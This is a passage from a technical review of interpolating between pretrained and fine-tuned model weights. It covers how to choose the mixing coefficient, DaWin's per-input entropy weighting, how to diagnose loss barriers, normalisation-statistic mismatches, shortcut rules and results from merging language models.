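On most of the datasets, the search adds at most 5% to the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. For ImageNet, the examples in step 1 were artificially corrupted photographs. Fine-tuned this way, CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 61.5% accuracy on the five natural shifts, compared with 54.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Interpolation raised these figures to 64.3% and 61.3%, respectively.

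To test whether the shifted examples mattered, Choi and colleagues repeated the search on iWildCam with reference examples. The score on new camera locations fell from 38.3 to 35.8, while the reference score rose from 51.0 to 52.3. Using more shifted examples did not help much. The score on new locations was 37.2 with 200 examples, 38.3 with 1,000 and 37.8 with 10,000. Settings found for satellite images scored 35.5 on iWildCam, barely above the 35.0 of ordinary fine-tuning, so the search has to be repeated for each task.

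Data from another shift can work better or worse for the search than reference data, depending on the shift. On CIFAR-10, searching with 100 corrupted images led to 95.5% accuracy on two re-collected test sets, compared with 95.1% for 100 reference images and 94.5% for 100 examples from CINIC, a different image collection.

The same labelled examples could be used to choose α directly. This would take about ten evaluations instead of hundreds of short training runs, and tuning one number is less likely to overfit than tuning twelve settings. Choi and colleagues do not report this comparison. Choosing α this way might have helped on iWildCam, where interpolation left the scores of ordinary fine-tuning unchanged, presumably because reference accuracy was highest at α = 1.

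How well such an α works depends on how similar the two shifts are. In the invented example, a developer with labelled sketches would choose 0.25 and lose 7 points on new cameras. A developer with labelled photographs from new cameras would choose 0.75 and lose 5 points on sketches.

### Unlabelled data and agreement between models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy when a developer has inputs from the shifted distribution but no labels. Two models' agreement is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, and measuring it requires no labels. When the reference and shifted accuracies of many models fall on a line, their agreements tend to fall on one too, and for neural networks the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept. A developer can fit the line to the agreements and use it to predict shifted accuracy from reference accuracy, as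 with the baseline for effective robustness, but without shifted labels.

The method requires several models and their predictions on both datasets. The developer can check that the agreements form a line before trusting the estimate. The pattern held for a wide range of networks and datasets, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* does not claim it is universal.

This estimate is useful for judging how severe a shift is, but a single line isn't enough to choose α. If the line rises, the model with the highest reference accuracy also has the highest predicted shifted accuracy, so the line gives the same α as reference data would. Interpolation is useful because it can lift a model above the line. To help choose α, the estimate would have to depend on each interpolated model's agreement with other models. Even then, models with neighbouring values of α would often agree because their weights are similar,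 whether or not their predictions were correct.

### A different α for each input

DaWin avoids choosing a single α. It mixes the weights according to how uncertain each endpoint is about the input, which it measures by entropy:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. If H_0(x) and H_1(x) are the entropies of the pretrained and fine-tuned models on input x, the coefficient is

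α(x) = e^(−H_1(x)) / (e^(−H_0(x)) + e^(−H_1(x)))

For example, if the fine-tuned model gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, its entropy is 0.39. If the pretrained model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its entropy is 1.03. The formula then gives α = 0.65. When both models are equally uncertain, α is 0.5.

Building new weights for every image would be slow, so DaWin groups similar coefficients:

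1. Calibrate both models with a temperature fitted to reference validation data.
2. Run both on all the test inputs and compute α(x) for each. By default, DaWin also adjusts the coefficients using all the inputs from the same test set.
3. Fit a statistical model that sorts the coefficients into a few groups, and replace each coefficient with its group's mean.
4. Build one interpolated model per group and run each input through the model for its group.

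Oh and colleagues used two to five groups in their ImageNet experiments. Sorting 50,000 inputs took about 30 seconds, and grouping changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points for ViT-B/32. Each input still needs three passes, one through each endpoint model and one through the interpolated model. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, then average accuracy on the five shifted sets.

| Model | Fine-tuned (%) | Single α chosen on reference data (%) | DaWin (%) |
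|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 78.4 / 47.1 | 79.1 / 51.0 | 78.7 / 54.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 82.8 / 56.3 | 83.5 / 64.2 | 83.4 / 66.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.0 / 70.6 | 87.3 / 73.2 | 86.9 / 76.0 |

DaWin gained about 3 points of accuracy under shift and lost up to 0.4 points on ImageNet. For ViT-B/32, it came within 0.6 points of the accuracy obtained by using labels to choose the best single α for each test set. The single α in the table is a weak baseline because it comes from reference data. However, Oh and colleagues also plotted nine fixed values of α, and DaWin achieved a better trade-off between ImageNet and shifted accuracy than any of them.

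Much of the gain comes from identifying which model is less uncertain for each image. Using only the model with the lower entropy gave 52.9% accuracy on the shifted sets with ViT-B/32, and averaging the two models' outputs with DaWin's coefficients gave 52.7%. Interpolating the weights instead gave 1.5 to 1.7 points more.

The method assumes that lower entropy means a better prediction. Oh and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two models' relative entropy and their relative loss, except on images that both models got wrong. A fine-tuned model that is confidently wrong under a shift would receive too large a share of the mix, and calibrating it on reference data may not prevent this. The default adjustment in step 2 also requires a batch of inputs from the same distribution. A system that must answer one request at a time would have to skip the adjustment or estimate it from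 earlier requests.

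## When interpolation stops working

Every method in the previous section assumes that some α below 1 gives a better model than the fine-tuned one. This can be false for two reasons. A loss barrier may separate the pretrained and fine-tuned models, so that the models between them do badly even on the reference distribution. Alternatively, the models between them may all work, but none improves on the fine-tuned one. Developers can sometimes fix the first problem by changing how they fine-tune the model or mix the weights. In the second case, it is sensible to keep the fine-tuned model.

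### A diagnosis from five models

Accuracies at five values of α are usually enough to tell these failures apart. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | α = 0 (%) | 0.25 (%) | 0.5 (%) | 0.75 (%) | α = 1 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Interpolation helps | 60 | 69 | 74 | 75 | 70 |
| Sound path, no gain | 60 | 64 | 67 | 69 | 70 |
| Broken path | 60 | 35 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| No output layer for the task at α = 0 | 1 | 8 | 45 | 68 | 70 |

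On the broken path, the midpoint is far less accurate than either endpoint. On the sound path without a gain, the intermediate models do slightly better than a random choice between the endpoints, but none beats the fine-tuned model. In the last row, accuracy rises all the way along the path, but it is low at small values of α because the pretrained model can't do the task yet. Someone who tests only those values could mistake this for a broken path.

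The test has three steps:

1. Measure the five models on held-out reference data. If an intermediate model is clearly worse than both endpoints, the path is broken.
2. If the path is broken, average the two models' outputs at the same α. If that works well, the models are worth combining and the fault lies in averaging their weights.
3. If the path is sound, measure the five models on labelled shifted data, because reference data can't rule out a gain under a shift.

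The DiWA runs with extreme hyperparameters are an example of step 2, since averaging their outputs worked much better than averaging their weights. But accuracy is only a rough guide to whether a barrier exists, because a barrier is a rise in loss, and accuracy can dip slightly below the straight line between the endpoints without one. Testing five points can also miss a narrow barrier.

### High learning rates and long fine-tuning

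In the model-soup experiments, Wortsman and colleagues saw barriers mainly at high learning rates, and the models trained at the highest rate, 10⁻⁴, ended far from the starting weights. Distance is a plausible cause, since the possible excess loss at the midpoint grows with the square of the distance between the endpoints. But they did not vary distance separately from the learning rate, so this is a conjecture. They also found these barriers between pairs of fine-tuned models, so a developer who wants to interpolate towards θ0 has to test that line separately.

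Longer fine-tuning gives the weights more time to move, but there is little evidence that length alone creates a barrier between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. When Frankle and colleagues trained their copies of two small networks for longer after the fork, the barriers did not change. Feng and colleagues' rule gave a smaller α after more epochs because the models had stopped reasoning, which is a different problem from a barrier.

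Even with a barrier in the middle, models close enough to α = 1 still work, because their weights are almost the same as the fine-tuned model's. A developer can therefore try α = 0.9 or 0.95 before fine-tuning again at a lower learning rate.

### Mismatched normalisation statistics

The means and standard deviations stored in batch-normalisation layers are not trainable weights, so code that interpolates only the trainable weights leaves them out. Suppose a value averages 0 in the pretrained network, 2 in the fine-tuned network and 1 in the interpolated one. If the interpolated network keeps the fine-tuned statistics, it subtracts 2 where it should subtract 1, and every later layer receives shifted inputs.

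Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, measured the effect in object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them. They fine-tuned detectors on two datasets, tabletop-22 and cardd-22, each with 247 images and 22 classes, and tested whether the detectors could still find objects outside those classes. An object counted as covered if the overlap between its true box and one of the detector's top 300 candidate boxes was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. For the YOLOX detector, coverage fell from 92.1% to 82.3% after fine-tuning on tabletop-22 and to 74.1% after fine-tuning on cardd-22.

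Interpolating both the trainable weights and the statistics at α = 0.75 recovered part of the lost coverage. To isolate the role of the statistics, Bui and colleagues also interpolated the trainable weights alone. The statistics accounted for 54% to 56% of the recovered coverage on tabletop-22 and about 35% on cardd-22, and the effect had the same direction in all five training runs on each dataset. Interpolating the statistics also raised accuracy on the 22 fine-tuning classes by nearly one point.

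Stochastic weight averaging solves the mismatch by remeasuring the statistics on the training data. Here, remeasuring them on the fine-tuning images worked less well than interpolating them. Coverage was 3.5 points lower on tabletop-22 and 2.2 points lower on cardd-22, with no clear change in accuracy on the fine-tuning classes. On tabletop-22, remeasuring was also worse than keeping the old fine-tuned statistics. Restoring the pretrained statistics in full recovered most of the coverage but lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning classes by 14.5 points.

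These comparisons changed only the statistics, so they show that the statistics affect the recovery, at least in YOLOX. The explanation for why the pretrained statistics suit objects outside the fine-tuning classes is still a conjecture. Interpolation helped less with mismatched statistics, but mixing the trainable weights alone still recovered 6.3 points of coverage on one dataset and 2.7 on the other. Bui and colleagues did not test for a loss barrier. They cite Neyshabur and colleagues as evidence that there is none, but that evidence comes from pairs of fine-tuned models.

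Most transformers avoid this problem because they normalise each input using that input's own values. CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder does use batch normalisation, which might help explain why Tian and colleagues found that straight interpolation fails for it, though they did not test this.

### Endpoints without a shared output layer

CLIP's caption vectors give the pretrained model a working last layer. Many other pretrained models have no output layer for the new task, so fine-tuning adds one that has no counterpart in θ0. Bui and colleagues kept the fine-tuned class layer and interpolated the rest. On tabletop-22, YOLOX's accuracy on the fine-tuning classes was 80.0 out of 100 at α = 0.75, 66.6 at α = 0.5 and 24.2 at α = 0.25. The class layer was trained on the fine-tuned features, so it should work less well as the features return to their pretrained state, but the experiment does not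 rule out other explanations.

One remedy is to interpolate the main part of the network, freeze it, and then retrain the output layer on the task's data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Robust Fine-tuning for Pre-trained 3D Point Cloud Models* for networks that recognise objects from sets of points in space. For the pretrained network ReCon, fine-tuned on scans of objects with the background removed, retraining raised the interpolated model's accuracy from 87.8% to 92.6%. The fully fine-tuned model scored 93.8%.

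A new classifier can't make up for bad features. Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured feature quality by training a linear classifier on each network's features for another dataset, which contains computer-designed objects. Its accuracy was 92.3% with the pretrained ReCon and 91.0% with the fine-tuned one, but only 83.8% with the network halfway between them (α = 0.5). This drop is consistent with a broken path, although the test measured features on another dataset rather than loss on the fine-tuning data.

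The dip did not appear when Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained network on a harder version of the scans. At α = 0.4, the network's features scored 92.8%, better than both endpoints. The researchers suggest that pretraining and fine-tuning pulled the weights in conflicting directions in the case that failed, but they did not test this.

### Different rules for the same data

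A barrier can also appear because two models fit the same data by different rules. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on three text-classification tasks, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some pairs of copies had large barriers between them, even though every copy started from the same pretrained model. The copies formed groups, with low loss on the lines within a group and barriers between groups.

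These groups behaved differently on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the judge thanked the actor" does not imply "the actor thanked the judge", although both contain the same words. One group behaved as if it ignored word order, while another used rules of thumb based on sentence structure. The link between group and behavior is a correlation, because the researchers did not control which rule each copy learned.

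In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) controlled which rule networks learned by adding artificial cues to images, such as a small box whose position indicated the class. Networks trained with the cue came to rely on it, and networks trained without it had to recognise the objects. Both kinds could achieve a low loss on images with the cue. Curved paths of low loss connected them, but the straight line between them crossed a barrier of high loss. This is stronger evidence that a difference in rules can produce a barrier, though only for simple cues that the researchers designed.

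If the fine-tuning data don't distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut, both rules give high reference accuracy, and something as arbitrary as example order may decide which one the model learns. Averaging several fine-tuned runs could then fail because the runs learned different rules. A greedy soup would leave out runs that lower its validation accuracy, but it starts with the run that scores highest on validation, which may use the shortcut.

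The effect of interpolating towards θ0 depends on which rule the pretrained model uses. If it uses the intended rule and fine-tuning teaches the shortcut, moving back could weaken the shortcut, unless the change of rule has created a loss barrier between the two models. Neither study establishes how often such a barrier arises between a large pretrained model and its own fine-tuned version.

If the pretrained model already uses the shortcut, no α will remove that reliance, even though the path may be sound. Lubana and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on images without the cue can leave a network dependent on it. Both endpoints then make the same mistake. If each gives "cow" a higher logit than "dog" for a dog on grass, so does any average of their logits. A network with averaged weights can behave differently from averaged logits, but there is no reason to expect it to correct the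 error.

As a remedy, Lubana and colleagues propose creating a barrier on purpose. Their method fine-tunes on a small set of images without the cue and adds a training term that raises the loss along the line back to the original network. So a flat path is not always a good sign. To find out whether a shortcut remains, a developer needs test examples where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

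### Sound paths without a gain

In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on 875 hours of Turkish. The word error rate on held-out recordings fell from 20.3% to 17.1%. Gündüz then tried five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7. The error rose steadily as the weights moved back towards the original model, with no sign of a barrier.

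This is weak evidence against interpolation for robustness, because the held-out recordings came from a collection that also supplied training data. The original model did worse on them than the fine-tuned one, so moving towards it unsurprisingly increased the error. On FLEURS, a separate collection of read speech, the error was 8.26% for the original model, 8.34% for the fine-tuned one and 8.32% at α = 0.7. Fine-tuning had barely raised the error there, so there was almost no loss for interpolation to reverse. Averaging three checkpoints from the fine-tuning run gave 8.16%, which is not a statistically significant improvement on the original model.

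Gündüz's earlier fine-tuning of a smaller Whisper model had done more damage. Across 20 conditions with different levels of noise and audio compression, one fine-tuned version had an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 10.9% before fine-tuning. Those versions would be a better test of interpolation, but on that benchmark Gündüz tested only a mix of two of them. Its error rate was 13.1%, about the same as that of the better version. Gündüz attributes the failure to both versions having moved away from the original model, so that mixing them did little to bring the weights back toward it, but did not test this explanation. The results for large-v3 come from a single fine-tuning run.

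Fine-tuning does not always damage performance elsewhere. Gündüz also fine-tuned two speech models on Kazakh recordings from one source and tested them on five others, such as podcasts and radio. Error on those five sources rose by 2.2 points for Whisper but fell by 3.5 points for MMS, which lacks Whisper's text-generating decoder. MMS therefore lost no accuracy there for interpolation to restore. Interpolation could still help, as it did on iWildCam in the original WiSE-FT experiments, where zero-shot CLIP was far worse than the fine-tuned model.

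The camera-trap study covers a harder kind of shift, in which the seasons and animals at one site change over time. Jeon and colleagues first fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way for each of 20 cameras. These models averaged 53.2% accuracy on the next period's images, compared with 75.8% for the pretrained model. Changing fewer weights and correcting for the rarity of some species raised their average to 82.2%. On another 50 cameras, interpolation raised the accuracy of models trained this way from 79.8% to 83.2%.

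That gain is a best case, because α was chosen using the test images. Setting α = 1 leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged, so choosing α in hindsight never has to lower accuracy, and the result doesn't show how often interpolation would fail in practice. Choosing the best model from any earlier period, also in hindsight, gave 86.1%, which suggests that the latest fine-tuned model was often a poor endpoint for interpolation.

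Jeon and colleagues blame both changes over time and the shortage of images of some species. They tested the first cause by training on images from every period at a site, which removes most of the shift. Ordinary fine-tuning still did worse than the pretrained model at 214 of 546 cameras, so changes over time can't be the only cause.

### Endpoints with little to contribute

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took four language models and collected twelve public versions of each, fine-tuned by different people for different purposes. Only 25% of these versions scored higher on average than their base model across 16 general benchmarks. The table shows what happened when the researchers combined randomly chosen versions by task arithmetic, which they describe as effectively averaging the task vectors.

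| Versions combined | Merges better than the base (%) | Average change (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25 | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88 | +0.50 |
| 6 | 100 | +0.74 |
| 12 | 100 | +1.02 |

Merging two versions was about as likely to hurt as to help, while larger merges gave small but consistent gains. Some of that consistency comes from the experimental design, because any two sets of ten from the same twelve versions share at least eight members. For one of the four base models, even the merge of all twelve scored 0.6 points below the best single version.

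Two more elaborate methods got worse as they combined more versions, and when they combined all twelve, they performed worse than the base for every model. They also moved the weights much further from the base. Hitit and colleagues suggest that these merges left the base model's basin, but they did not measure the loss between the base and merged weights. They also attribute the decline to conflicts between unrelated versions, because merging mathematics and medical models barely reduced performance. That comparison changes the models as well as the amount of conflict, so it supports the explanation but does not prove it.

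Adversarial inputs are examples altered slightly to make a model fail. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) averaged the weights of networks trained to resist different kinds of alteration. Changing the proportions in the average smoothly increased resistance to one kind while reducing resistance to another, and some averages resisted a given kind of alteration better than the network trained against it. Averaging can therefore preserve this resistance when the original networks have it. Ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning do not usually provide it, and better performance on sketches or photos from new cameras is no evidence that an interpolated model will withstand a deliberate attack.
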